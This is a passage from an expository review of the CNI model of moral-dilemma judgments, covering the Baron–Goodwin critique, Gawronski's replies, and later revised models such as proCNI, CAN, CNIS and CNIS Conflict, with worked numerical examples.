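These explanations are hard to separate using trolley-type dilemmas alone. Suppose that individuals answer as Anna does and accept 44 per cent of sacrifices, while groups accept 56 per cent. A change in any one of the parameters could produce the increase:

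| | C | N | I | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Groups, if only C changes | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Groups, if only N changes | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Groups, if only I changes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The most informative case is a forbidden action whose benefits are too small to justify it (p2). Groups that had become more sensitive to consequences would be less willing to push a man off a bridge to spare five people minor injuries, while groups that had lost some of their respect for norms or reluctance to act would be more willing.

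Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used the CNI model to compare these possibilities. Groups had a higher C than individuals but did not differ from them in N or I. The groups' greater acceptance of sacrifices therefore came from closer attention to whether the benefits outweighed the harm, with no sign of a general willingness to cause harm.

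This counts against the idea that groups accept sacrifices because discussion calms people down. Acute stress raised both I and N in the study of Chinese students, so less stress should lower both. Better reasoning more naturally explains a higher C, though the model cannot show how groups reached their answers. One member might have pointed out a consequence that the others had missed, or the group might have read the stories more carefully. But careless reading lowers N as well as C, so more careful reading alone should have raised both.

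Rokosz and colleagues also conclude that groups are no less concerned than individuals about violating norms. That depends on what "concerned" means, because N applies only to answers that do not follow the consequences. In the invented example where only C changes, N stays at 0.50, but the share of all answers that follow the norm falls from 35 to 27.5 per cent. The groups would catch the falling man less often when saving him meant that five others would die (0.39 instead of 0.49). Groups can therefore break norms more often when the greater good requires it, even if N is unchanged.

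## The dispute over what the parameters measure, 2020 to 2021

All these findings depend on participants understanding the dilemmas as Gawronski's group intended. In May 2020, Baron and Goodwin argued that many participants do not, and that the CNI parameters can therefore mislead. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues defended the model that November in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. Baron and Goodwin replied in March 2021.

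### What participants took the stories to mean

In the abduction dilemma, guerrillas threaten to behead a journalist unless his government pays a ransom, which they will spend on either weapons or food for their families. The participant plays the president. In two versions the president can veto a payment that Congress has approved, and in the other two he can approve the payment himself. Gawronski's group assumed a norm of saving the journalist, which would forbid the veto and require the payment. But Baron and Goodwin pointed out that many people think governments should never pay kidnappers. Someone who refuses to pay for that reason is following a norm, yet the refusal lowers N.

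In three of the original six stories, the norm requires the participant to stop a colleague from doing harm by reporting him. Baron and Goodwin argued that most people feel a weaker duty to stop someone else from killing than not to kill. Reporting a colleague also has its own consequences. For example, a police officer who keeps quiet about his partner's use of torture might be legally liable, so he could report it out of self-interest and still appear to be following a norm.

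Disagreements like these could explain why, in the first 2017 study, 29 per cent of answers approved of acting when consequences and norms both opposed it, and 32 per cent rejected acting when both favoured it. Baron and Goodwin called such answers "perverse". Gawronski and Ng object to this word as a judgement on the participants, and "contrary" is more neutral.

To find out where contrary answers come from, Baron and Goodwin gave 100 members of an internet panel four versions each of five stories. Two were the original abduction and immune-deficiency dilemmas, and three were new stories they had tried to make clearer. After each choice, participants said which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either one. When classified by the participant's own judgements, an answer was contrary only if neither judgement supported it.

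| | Contrary by the researchers' classification | Contrary by the participant's own |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction, both oppose acting | 26% | 7% |
| Abduction, both favour acting | 32% | 4% |
| Immune deficiency, both oppose acting | 26% | 7% |
| Immune deficiency, both favour acting | 40% | 9% |
| New stories, range | 2–23% | 1–5% |

In their comments, one participant wanted to fly in specialists to treat the student, and another believed that ransoms should never be paid. In a second experiment with 100 other people, the immune-deficiency story again produced contrary answers in 28 to 29 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 11 per cent for four new, simpler stories.

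This is good evidence that the original stories are ambiguous, but it does not establish that ambiguity caused most of the contrary answers. Participants classified each story after making their choice, and they seem to have adjusted the classification to suit it. In the second experiment's incongruent dilemmas, consequences and norms always favoured different options, so participants' judgements of the two should have had a perfect negative correlation, but the average correlation was 0.37. Baron and Goodwin call this "belief overkill", meaning that people persuade themselves that everything supports their choice. This would also make a careless answer look like a considered disagreement. Participants who answered faster gave more contrary answers (the correlation with response time was −0.63 in the second experiment), and Baron and Goodwin themselves concluded that carelessness was probably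 the major cause in that sample.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

Gawronski and colleagues replied that participants do not need to recognise the norm in a story for N to be valid, because N measures only whether their answers conform to the norm, whatever the reason. They distinguished following a rule from merely conforming to it. A driver who keeps below the speed limit because his car cannot go any faster conforms to the limit without following it.

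This reading is right for a model that describes only people's answers, but it weakens some conclusions researchers have drawn from N. If N does not show whether people have norms in mind, a low N cannot show that people disregard norms. Gawronski and colleagues accepted that "sensitivity to moral norms" was not an ideal name and suggested that describing the parameter in terms of causing and preventing harm would be less ambiguous.

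They also argued that if participants had not answered as though they accepted the intended norms, the model would have fitted badly and N would have been near zero. In fact, the model fitted 21 of their 23 published studies, and N was above zero in every sample except one group selected for high psychopathy. Baron and Goodwin considered this too weak a test. N can be above zero when most participants read the stories as intended, even if a sizeable minority does not, and that minority can still change the results. They gave invented examples to show that misreadings need not spoil the fit:

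| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stories | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Benefits of acting are unclear | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Duty to act is weaker than duty not to | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The model fits all three rows perfectly, because p1 − p2 equals p3 − p4 in each. In the second row, people doubt that acting has the better outcome, so they act 20 percentage points less often in the two versions where acting is meant to have the better outcome. This changes all three parameters. If one group is more likely than another to have such doubts, the groups will differ on C, N and I even if they would give the same answers to clear stories.

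In a separate reply, Gawronski and colleagues agreed that norms against causing harm tend to be stronger than norms that require preventing it, but said that the model captures this asymmetry in the difference between N and I. In the third row, I rises, but N also halves. Baron and Goodwin have the stronger argument here, because a weaker duty cannot be distinguished from a general preference for inaction using the three parameters alone.

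Baron and Goodwin also built a rival model that attributes every contrary answer to ambiguity. On data from a study of psychopathy, its average absolute error was smaller than the CNI model's (0.035 against 0.042), though its squared error was larger. The comparison is biased towards the rival model, which takes three of the four rates as given and predicts only the fourth. Still, the result supports Baron and Goodwin's point that a good fit is weak evidence for any one explanation.

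### Checking the stories one by one

Gawronski and colleagues proposed a different test of the stories. Even if a story produces many contrary answers, people should still choose to act more often when the benefits of acting outweigh the harms, and when a norm requires action rather than forbids it. They checked this for each story in the eight 2017 studies.

The abduction dilemma did not manipulate the norm as intended. In the first study, 67 per cent of participants approved of vetoing the ransom if the money would buy weapons, and 44 per cent if it would buy food. Approval of paying it was 28 per cent for weapons and 60 per cent for food. On average, people were therefore more willing to take the supposedly forbidden action (vetoing) than the required one (paying). The norm had no significant effect in six of the studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Baron and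 Goodwin had been right to doubt this dilemma, and Gawronski and colleagues advised researchers to stop using it.

Repeating the 2017 analyses without the abduction dilemma did not change the statistical significance of 23 of the 24 comparisons between groups. In the other, women's higher C in one study was no longer significant. The abduction dilemma was therefore not responsible for the main findings, but it did affect the size of the parameters. Without it, men's N in the first study rose from 0.15 to 0.23, so a value of N can be interpreted only in relation to the dilemmas used to measure it.

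Gawronski and colleagues reported that consequences influenced the answers to every story, but their own figures show this less consistently. In the transplant dilemma, where a surgeon can take a comatose patient's organs to help five others, consequences had no significant effect in four of the eight studies. In one study of the immune-deficiency dilemma, 30.4 per cent of participants approved of giving the student the deadly drug both when the virus was killing people and when it caused stomach cramps.

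Combining the stories also hides how much they differ. In the first study, consequences changed the overall rate of action by 22 percentage points when a norm forbade the action and 19 points when a norm required it, which is close enough for the model to fit. But the corresponding changes were 49 and 24 points in the torture dilemma, and about 5 and 12 points in the immune-deficiency dilemma. The good overall fit comes partly from combining stories that depart from the model in opposite directions.

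Baron and Goodwin asked researchers to check whether each finding holds across stories, and reported that the effect of cognitive load came largely from one version of a single story. The effect of load on the I parameter remained significant in both studies when the abduction dilemma was excluded, but Gawronski and colleagues did not report the effect for each of the other stories.

### Psychopathy and ambiguous stories

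The story checks do not refute Baron and Goodwin's claim about psychopathy, because a story can work as intended on average even if people with psychopathic traits read it differently from everyone else.

Baron and Goodwin reanalysed Luke and Gawronski's data on psychopathy, using only participants who had given their own moral views. Those with the highest psychopathy scores approved of acting about equally often whether consequences and norms both favoured it or both opposed it. Overall preference for utilitarian answers (p1 − p4) rose by 0.11 for each point on the psychopathy scale, but this association disappeared (−0.01) once Baron and Goodwin controlled for the number of contrary answers. They suggested that psychopathy might affect how people interpret ambiguous stories rather than how much they care about consequences or norms.

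The CNI equations show why this analysis cannot decide between the two explanations. Adding the rates of the two kinds of contrary answer gives:

p2 + (1 − p3) = (1 − C) × (1 − N)

Frequent contrary answers and low sensitivity to consequences and norms are therefore two descriptions of the same pattern. The reanalysis suggests that people with psychopathic traits respond less to both consequences and norms, with no special preference for consequences. That agrees with Gawronski's view that psychopathy does not make people more utilitarian. But indifference, carelessness and unusual interpretations of the stories would all produce the same result.

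Gawronski and colleagues argued that people high in psychopathy should have a low N, so the finding supports the model. This is reasonable, but an unusual reading of the stories could also produce a low N. Their stronger argument is that the associations with psychopathy depend on whether people report their own standards or society's, which carelessness alone would not explain.

Answering the question requires an experiment that measures psychopathy and asks participants how they understand each story. Baron and Goodwin did not measure psychopathy, and Gawronski's group did not ask about interpretations. The critics have therefore identified a real alternative explanation but have not provided direct evidence for it.

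### Why I depends on contrary answers

The most technical objection is also the clearest. In the CNI tree, only one branch leads people to act when consequences and norms both oppose it, and only one leads them to do nothing when both favour acting:

p2 = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

1 − p3 = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I

Dividing the second rate by the sum of the two removes C and N:

I = (1 − p3) ÷ ((1 − p3) + p2)

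For Anna, this gives 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.60. Her I is the share of her contrary answers in which she did nothing. With real data, the estimation program also uses p1 and p4 to reduce the effect of chance variation, but it cannot estimate I without contrary answers.

This helps explain why the I parameter is so unreliable for individuals. Consequences and norms agree in 24 of the 48 dilemmas. Anna would give contrary answers to only about four of those 24, so one mistaken answer could noticeably change her I.

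If nobody gives a contrary answer, p2 is 0 and p3 is 1, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which has no value. Baron and Goodwin illustrate this with a health service that can offer all its members a screening test that saves 1,000 lives, or offer half of them, chosen at random, a better test that saves 1,100. The first option is fairer, but the second has better consequences. Suppose half the participants choose fairness, half choose the extra lives, and nobody chooses a test that is worse on both counts. Then C is 0.50, N is 1 and I cannot be estimated.

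Researchers therefore face a trade-off, because clearer stories give them less information about I. Gawronski and colleagues denied that the model needs contrary answers and said that large numbers of them would make it fit badly and push C and N towards zero. They were right about C and N but wrong about the fit. Ben's answers fit the equations perfectly, even though he gives contrary answers at rates of 0.44 and 0.36. In 2024, Gawronski and Ng accepted the methodological objection, acknowledging that estimation fails when every answer follows consequences or every answer follows norms, and that I is unreliable when a mixture of the two explains all the answers. Human samples usually contain many contrary answers, so the problem is more serious for unusually consistent respondents, which may include language models.

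A strict rule against doing harm can produce contrary answers, so they are not necessarily mistakes. But an aversion to acting has to be very strong to outweigh both a norm and the better outcome. Many people may have a milder aversion that affects their choice only when the other considerations are evenly balanced.

The CNI model cannot represent this milder kind. Suppose people always act when both considerations favour it and never when both oppose it, but act only 40 per cent of the time when the two conflict. Then p1 − p2 is 0.40 and p3 − p4 is 0.60, although the model requires them to be equal. These people clearly lean towards inaction when the considerations conflict, but they give no contrary answers from which to calculate I.

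### Which parameter comes first

The model estimates C as a share of all answers and N as a share of those that do not follow consequences. Researchers could just as well estimate N as a share of all answers and C as a share of those that do not follow norms. Both versions fit any set of data equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the data which is right.

Anna's rates of action are 0.44, 0.14, 0.79 and 0.49. With C first, her C is 0.30 and her N is 0.50. With N first, the calculation is:

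N = p4 − p2 = 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35

C = (p1 − p2) ÷ (1 − N) = 0.30 ÷ 0.65 = 0.46

The I parameter stays at 0.60 because its formula contains neither C nor N. In both versions, 30 per cent of Anna's answers follow consequences, 35 per cent follow norms and 35 per cent follow neither. Yet she appears more sensitive to norms in one version and more sensitive to consequences in the other. Comparing the sizes of one person's C and N therefore makes no sense without accounting for which version produced them.

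Comparisons between groups can have the same problem. Baron and Goodwin describe one group in which 40 per cent of answers follow consequences and 40 per cent follow norms, and another in which both figures are 20 per cent. With C first, the groups differ by 0.20 on C and 0.42 on N. Putting N first swaps these figures, so the larger difference appears on whichever parameter comes second.

Baron and Goodwin then tried to show that real findings depended on the order, but they used a version of process dissociation instead of the CNI model. They later called this attempt "misguided". Gawronski and colleagues did the proper analysis by refitting all eight 2017 studies with N first. Every effect they had originally reported as significant remained so, and three of the 24 comparisons became significant that had not been before.

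This is a good answer to the charge that the 2017 effects were products of the chosen order. It does not settle how large the effects are relative to each other, as these differences between groups show:

| | C gap, C first | N gap, C first | C gap, N first | N gap, N first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men, study 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Women higher than men, study 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
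| High psychopathy lower than low, study 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| High psychopathy lower than low, study 2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

In the second gender study, the larger difference moves from N to C. Women also have a significantly higher C in both studies when N comes first, but in only one when C comes first. This weakens the conclusion that men and women differ mainly in their response to norms. Psychopathy still affects N more than C, but by a much smaller margin.

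Gawronski and colleagues defended putting C first by arguing that, in Greene's theory, deliberate reasoning overrides emotional reactions when it occurs, but they accepted that the choice is arbitrary. Baron and Goodwin asked why researchers should use an ordered model if they must keep checking that the order makes no difference. Some later scoring methods avoid the problem by having no order.

### Other ways to measure a preference for inaction

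Baron and Goodwin originally objected to treating a preference for inaction as separate from deontological judgement, but the two sides largely resolved this disagreement during the exchange. Gawronski and colleagues agreed that the I parameter can reflect the rule "first, do no harm". Baron and Goodwin accepted that researchers could reasonably reserve "deontological" for specifically moral considerations.

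Disagreement continued over whether the CNI design measures a general preference for action or inaction well. Baron and Goodwin reasoned that if people have such a preference, those who act more often in one type of dilemma should also act more often in the others. They found almost no such consistency in the 2017 data. But differences in people's sensitivity to consequences (C) and norms (N) could conceal it. Someone who responds strongly to both will act often when both favour acting and seldom when both oppose it, which pushes the correlation between those two types of dilemma below zero.

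Gawronski's own evidence gives a better reason for doubt. Gawronski and colleagues split the answers from Körner's four studies into two halves and used the parameters from each half to predict traditional utilitarian scores in the other. N was a significant predictor in all eight analyses, C in seven and I in four. Split-half reliability was 0.35 for I, 0.65 for C and 0.67 for N. The results support the claim that the traditional score mixes different influences, but they also confirm that I is the weakest of the three measures.

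As one alternative, Baron and Goodwin suggest using many cases in which action and inaction have identical outcomes and no norm favours either, such as a vaccine that causes exactly as much harm as it prevents. A person who consistently chose inaction in such cases would have a general preference for it. Opinions about particular subjects such as vaccination could still affect the answers, so the cases would have to cover different subjects.

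They also tested the screening story and a similar one about vaccines on 118 people. The norm in both was equal treatment, which does not itself favour action or inaction. They varied which choice required action by changing which option was already planned and which was new. Fewer than 3 per cent of answers to the congruent versions were contrary. In the screening story, 41 per cent of participants chose saving more lives over equal treatment when this meant changing the plan, and 44 per cent when it meant keeping the plan.

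Baron and Goodwin estimated each person's preference for action from the conflicting cases alone. The estimates from the two stories correlated at 0.31, which suggests that the preference is partly general. The preference could also be a liking for new tests and vaccines, because acting always meant choosing the new option.

Their most ambitious proposal is a drift-diffusion model, which uses response times as well as answers. In this model, reasons for each option accumulate, with some randomness, until the balance reaches the boundary for one option and the person chooses it. A preference for inaction would place the starting point closer to the inaction boundary. The model can represent someone who considers consequences and norms together, but participants would have to answer many similar dilemmas. It would also need stronger evidence than a model that only describes the answers, because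 it is a theory of how people reach them.

Baron and Goodwin's equal-treatment design is more practical than the CNI stories and measures action preferences more cleanly. But like the traditional trolley score, it gives only one number for the balance between norms and consequences, so it cannot distinguish more concern for lives from less concern for equal treatment. The CNI design, despite its ambiguities, is still more useful for that purpose.

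## Revised models and scoring methods, 2020 to 2026

Baron and Goodwin wanted to replace the CNI dilemmas with a different kind, but other researchers kept most of the design and tried to repair it. Early on, they questioned the assumption that norms requiring an action are as strong as norms forbidding one.

### Inertia in the proCNI model

Hennig and Hütter avoided that assumption in 2020 by leaving out norms that require action. In their proCNI model, as Gawronski and Ng describe it, a norm forbids the harm in every dilemma, and the benefits of the harm are either large or small, as in process dissociation (PD). The dilemmas also differ in their default, which is what happens if nobody interferes. For example, a machine might be about to drop the man from the footbridge unless the participant switches it off. Someone who never interferes would not push the man in the ordinary dilemma but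 would let the machine drop him.

The proCNI model's I parameter measures this inertia, a reluctance to change the course of events, whereas the CNI model's I measures a preference for inaction. A result for one may therefore not hold for the other. Gawronski and Ng also object that N in the proCNI model has the same fault as D in PD, because people may reject a forbidden harm simply because they dislike acting. The objection is weaker for stories like the machine example, where stopping the harm requires action. A person who dislikes acting would let the man fall, and the model would count that answer as inertia.

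However, the proCNI model applies to a narrower set of cases. It covers forbidden harms, but not a duty to rescue someone from an illness or accident, such as the duty to send the student home for treatment.

### Scores without a tree

Liu and Liao's CAN algorithm of 2021 has no tree, so researchers do not have to decide whether C or N comes first. It calculates three scores directly from the four rates of action. For Anna, whose rates are 0.44, 0.14, 0.79 and 0.49, they are:

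C = average of p1 and p3 − average of p2 and p4 = 0.615 − 0.315 = 0.30

N = average of p3 and p4 − average of p1 and p2 = 0.64 − 0.29 = 0.35

A = average of all four rates = 0.465

C is the increase in her rate of action when acting does more good than harm, and N is the increase when a norm requires the action. A is her overall rate of action, and a value below 0.5 means she leans towards inaction. N is a share of all her answers here, so it is 0.35 rather than the 0.50 in the CNI model.

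The algorithm produces scores even when nobody gives a contrary answer, so it is useful for very consistent respondents. It can also detect a mild reluctance to act that the CNI model misses. In the earlier example, the people who never give a contrary answer and who act 40 per cent of the time when consequences and norms conflict score 0.50 on C, 0.50 on N and 0.45 on A.

However, the three scores tend to be correlated. If Anna's C rose to 0.60 while her N in the CNI model stayed at 0.50, norms could influence only 40 per cent of her answers, and her CAN score for N would fall from 0.35 to 0.20. Gawronski and Ng warn that an effect on one score can produce a spurious effect on another or hide a real one. They recommend controlling statistically for the other two scores, after which the results usually agree with those of the CNI model. "Spurious" is a little strong, though, since Anna really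 would follow the norm in fewer of her answers.

The A score has a similar complication. If the CNI equations hold, it equals 0.5 + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (0.5 − I), where C, N and I are the CNI model's parameters. Two people with the same I can therefore have different A scores, and A moves closer to 0.5 as people respond more to consequences or norms.

Like the CNI model, the algorithm assumes invariance. In the earlier example, the people who respond more to forbidding norms act at the same rates as Anna, so they would receive the same CAN scores, including an A score that wrongly suggests they are reluctant to act.

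### Dilemmas that differ in difficulty

Both the CNI model and the CAN algorithm usually treat all dilemmas of one type as interchangeable. Chen, Lugu and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring Individual Moral Inclination for the CNI Test*, instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a mathematics test, a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. Chen and colleagues apply this idea at each fork of the CNI tree. Every person has a score for C, N and I, and every dilemma has a location value at each fork, which works like the difficulty of a question. The chance that an answer follows consequences, for example, is:

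1 ÷ (1 + e^(location − score))

The chance is 50 per cent when a person's score equals the story's location, and 73 per cent when the score is one unit higher. The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would make higher scores reduce the chance. In some studies, consequences hardly affected answers to the immune-deficiency story. This method can give such a story a high location for C, so that ignoring consequences there lowers people's personal scores less.

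Chen and colleagues tested the method on published answers from 161 people to 24 dilemmas, once with consequences first and once with norms first. The model fitted well, and comparisons with standard CNI scores and with psychopathy supported its validity. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, a 2025 study, used the method to score individuals.

This approach lets researchers score individuals without doubling the number of dilemmas, but 24 answers still provide less information than 48. Each dilemma has one rate of action and three location values, so the estimates must depend heavily on the model's assumptions and on how answers to different dilemmas correlate. Researchers must also still choose which parameter comes first in the model.

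### A third answer: skip

When participants can choose only action or inaction, the four types of dilemma provide only four rates, too few to estimate separate values of C and N for different types. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer therefore let participants skip a dilemma if they were undecided. With three possible answers, each type provides two independent rates, eight in all. Their CNIS model can use these to estimate a C for each type, an N for forbidden actions, an N for required actions, an I, and a new parameter S for skipping.

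The model assumes that people skip only when neither consequences nor norms decide their answer, so the rate of skipping is (1 − C) × (1 − N) × S. If S is 0.20, Anna should skip 7 per cent of every type of dilemma. The people who resemble her but respond more to forbidding norms should skip 5.6 per cent of dilemmas about forbidden actions and 8.4 per cent of those about required actions. Skips could therefore reveal this difference, which the original design could not.

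In the first experiment, 486 people judged 40 dilemmas based on ten stories, and could skip up to ten dilemmas. In one story, a doctor can produce a vaccine only by infecting 100 people, all of whom will die. The vaccine will save either about 500 lives or about 100, depending on the version. In the versions where a norm requires action, the doctor can veto a plan to use the vaccine.

Neither N nor C was constant across the four types of dilemma. N was 0.16 higher for required actions than for forbidden ones (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.27), the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin's argument implied. C was between 0.10 and 0.14 lower in dilemmas where a norm required an action whose harms exceeded its benefits than in the other three types.

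A second experiment with 1,040 people again favoured separate parameters. The separate-parameter model has eight parameters for eight rates, so it naturally fits the averages well, but it also had better expected accuracy on new data in a comparison that penalises unnecessary complexity.

Surprisingly, required actions carry more weight. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that people take the offer of a veto as a hint that the plan is wrong. They attribute the low C to a confusing double negative, because participants had to say that a veto was not acceptable to follow the consequences.

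The wording of the question could explain both results. Someone who thinks the doctor may either use the vaccine or veto it will agree that a veto is acceptable. When the vaccine would save 500 lives, the model counts this answer as following the norm, which raises N for required actions and lowers C for that type of dilemma. Researchers could test this by asking "Would you veto it?" instead.

Gawronski and Ng doubt the finding itself. People usually judge doing harm to be worse than allowing it. Most CNI stories do not involve stopping another person's harmful act, but Gawronski and Ng say that these stories showed the same asymmetry. They suspect that the skip option distorted people's answers. In the two experiments, 74.0 per cent of skips were on incongruent dilemmas, where consequences and norms conflict and researchers most need answers.

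The second experiment partly addresses this objection. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer told one group that people typically skip at most 10 per cent of the time, and another group that people typically skip at least 25 per cent of the time. The first group skipped 3.9 per cent of dilemmas and the second skipped 12.8 per cent. S was 0.19 higher in the second group, but C, N and I did not reliably differ. If skipping seriously distorted those three parameters, tripling it would probably have changed them. But both groups could skip, so the comparison cannot show how people would have answered without that option.

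The violations made little difference to the substantive results in the first experiment, where the models with and without invariance gave similar averages and correlations. In both versions, the gender differences in N and I disappeared once the researchers accounted for psychopathy. This does not establish that psychopathic traits cause the differences, since the researchers measured everything in a single session.

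### Feeling torn

People skip incongruent dilemmas more often than congruent ones, which is also a problem for the CNIS model. The model can explain the extra skips only by lowering C or N, which implies that people care less about consequences or norms in those dilemmas. They may instead skip because they care about both.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, proposed the CNIS Conflict model to allow for this. It keeps the CNIS tree for congruent dilemmas and adds two parameters for incongruent ones. Con is the probability that a person detects a conflict, and Res is the probability of resolving a detected conflict. The new branches are:

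| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Conflict, then an answer that follows consequences | Con × Res × C ÷ (C + N) |
| Conflict, then an answer that follows the norm | Con × Res × N ÷ (C + N) |
| Conflict, then a skip | Con × (1 − Res) |
| No conflict, so the CNIS tree applies | 1 − Con |

Suppose Anna has a Con of 0.40, a Res of 0.80 and an S of 0.10, along with her usual C of 0.30, N of 0.50 and I of 0.60. In 100 trolley-type dilemmas, she detects a conflict in 40 and skips 8 of them. She resolves the other 32, accepting the sacrifice in 12 and refusing it in 20. The remaining 60 go through the CNIS tree. In total, she accepts about 38 sacrifices, refuses 52 and skips 10. She would skip only 3 or 4 of 100 congruent dilemmas.

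The model does not fix in advance which consideration prevails when someone detects a conflict, but it does not completely remove the problem of order. In the ordinary tree, C and N are still shares of different totals, so the fraction C ÷ (C + N) combines quantities that are not directly comparable.

The Conflict model is also more ambitious than the CNI model. Gawronski's group uses C, N and I to describe patterns of answers, but Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer treat detecting and resolving a conflict as psychological processes. They argue that the CNI model wrongly predicts equal levels of conflict in congruent and incongruent dilemmas. They acknowledge that this criticism applies to the CNI model only as a theory of moral judgement. As a measurement tool, it does not predict how much conflict people feel.

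### Revised stories

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer wrote or revised twelve stories for the new model. In each story, sacrificing one person would either save five or achieve something trivial. They left out the abduction and torture dilemmas because ransom payments and guilty victims involve special norms. In the versions where a norm requires action, an assistant has already planned the sacrifice, believing that the participant wants it. The participant can cancel the plan without defying a colleague or superior, which answers one of Baron and Goodwin's objections.

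The change brings the design close to the proCNI model. Someone who prefers inaction now leaves the current plan in place, whether or not it includes a killing, so the I parameter could equally well measure inertia. The required action is also now to stop a killing planned on the participant's behalf, rather than to rescue someone from illness or accident.

Every story had two further versions, based on the doctrine of double effect. In one, the victim's death was the means of saving the five, and in the other it was a foreseen side effect. The model estimates C and N separately for each version. The researchers set two pairs of C parameters equal because pilot studies had favoured this, which left 14 parameters for 16 independent rates.

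### Judging other people's arguments

In the first experiment, 787 people completed two sessions a week apart, judging 12 dilemmas in each. They then did a "scorekeeping" task, in which they read about two fictitious people who had answered the same dilemmas in opposite ways, one utilitarian and one deontological, and criticised each other's answers. Participants said whether they found each criticism compelling and chose which person's work the survey platform should approve. The platform's workers are paid only if their work is approved, so the choice was a familiar kind of sanction.

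Participants did this once for killing as a means and once for killing as a side effect. Another fictitious pair disagreed about whether people have a duty to make personal sacrifices for distant strangers, or whether doing so is admirable but optional. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer used a statistical method that sorts people by their patterns of response, and found four groups:

| Group | Share of participants | Killing as a means | Killing as a side effect |
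|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 54.1% | Sided with refusal | Sided with refusal |
| Utilitarianism | 21.7% | Sided with the sacrifice | Sided with the sacrifice |
| Altruism | 13.7% | No strong preference | No strong preference |
| Double effect | 10.4% | Sided with refusal | Sided with the sacrifice |

The altruism group stood out by treating help for distant strangers as a duty. In a version of the switch dilemma that let participants choose to sacrifice themselves, this group preferred that option. Its C and N values in the ordinary CNI dilemmas were both among the lowest, so low values on both do not always indicate indifference to morality. The exact number of groups is uncertain because the researchers compared only models with two, three and four groups, and four fitted best.

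People's positions in the scorekeeping task generally matched their own answers to the dilemmas. The utilitarian group had one of the highest C values and one of the lowest N values, while the deontology group had the highest N. However, all four groups responded to the difference between means and side effects, even though only one defended it. The difference should not matter in itself on a utilitarian view, but participants who sided with the utilitarian in both cases still tended to follow consequences less, and norms more, when the death was a means.

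The stories did not isolate this distinction perfectly, because the victim "will die" in the means versions but "will highly likely die" in the side-effect versions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer calculate that this raises the expected benefit only from 4 lives to between 4.05 and 4.10, too little for a careful weighing of expected lives to explain why the double-effect group changed sides. Participants may still have reacted to the wording itself, since earlier experiments had shown that replacing "will" with "might" lowered C.

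### What the groups reveal about conflicting views

The scorekeeping task also let people accept a criticism of the side they supported. Outside the altruism group, Con values, estimated from people's own dilemma answers, were higher among those who did this more often. This suggests that Con reflects some awareness of the case for the other side.

Greene's theory does not easily explain the deontology group's results. If people in this group were only reacting automatically, they should not have noticed a conflict, but the model's results suggest that they detected and resolved conflicts. The utilitarian group did so more often, which gives the theory some support. However, exposure to arguments from both sides did not produce a utilitarian majority.

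The experiment bears on the dispute between Kahane's and Conway's groups about whether people accept sacrificing others out of concern for the greater good. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that the concern is real but limited to the dilemma at hand. Within the utilitarian group, people with more psychopathic traits had lower C and N, as did those who believed that morality means pursuing one's own interests. This makes antisocial motives an unlikely explanation for a high C. But the utilitarian group did not generally think people have a duty to make personal sacrifices to help strangers.

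That conclusion may understate the utilitarian group's concern for others, which seems to have extended somewhat beyond the dilemmas, though it fell well short of what a utilitarian philosopher would demand. On a separate set of questions about helping distant strangers, the group judged selfish choices more harshly than the deontology group did, but less harshly than the altruism group did.

### Testing the conflict parameters

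A preregistered second experiment tested whether Con and Res measure what their names suggest. The 1,013 participants received instructions, similar to those in the earlier CNIS study, that either encouraged or discouraged skipping. Those encouraged to skip did so in about 13 per cent of incongruent dilemmas, compared with 2 per cent for those discouraged. As predicted, Res was lower in the encouraged group, while Con did not reliably differ. S was slightly higher in the encouraged group, although the instruction was not supposed to affect it.

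Participants also rated how torn they felt on a seven-point scale. Ratings were about two points higher for incongruent dilemmas than for congruent ones, so people noticed the conflict. The ratings were less closely related to individual values of Con, with a correlation of 0.34 among people encouraged to skip and 0.13 among the others. The model estimates unresolved conflict from skips, so a group that skips 2 per cent of incongruent dilemmas provides very little information about it.

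The third experiment compared 308 people who could skip with 297 who had to choose. Those who could skip were more confident when they chose action or inaction in an incongruent dilemma. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer interpret this as a benefit of allowing skips, since undecided people no longer have to give answers they do not believe in. But turning the least certain answers into skips would raise average confidence even if nobody felt more certain.

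The group without a skip option matters more for the dispute about invariance. The CNI model failed to reproduce that group's average rates of action, even with separate C and N values for means and side effects. The skip option cannot have caused this failure, but the revised stories may have, because the model has usually fitted data from the original ones. The Conflict model reproduced the average answers of the group that could skip, but did not fully capture the differences between individuals.

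The first experiment again found violations of invariance in all four groups. Where N differed between the two kinds of norm, it was higher for required actions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that people resent an assistant planning a killing in their name. The result is compatible with the usual view that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to help, because both versions of these stories involve the same norm against killing. All three experiments also asked whether the action was acceptable, so the wording of the question remains a possible explanation.

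### Fewer contrary answers

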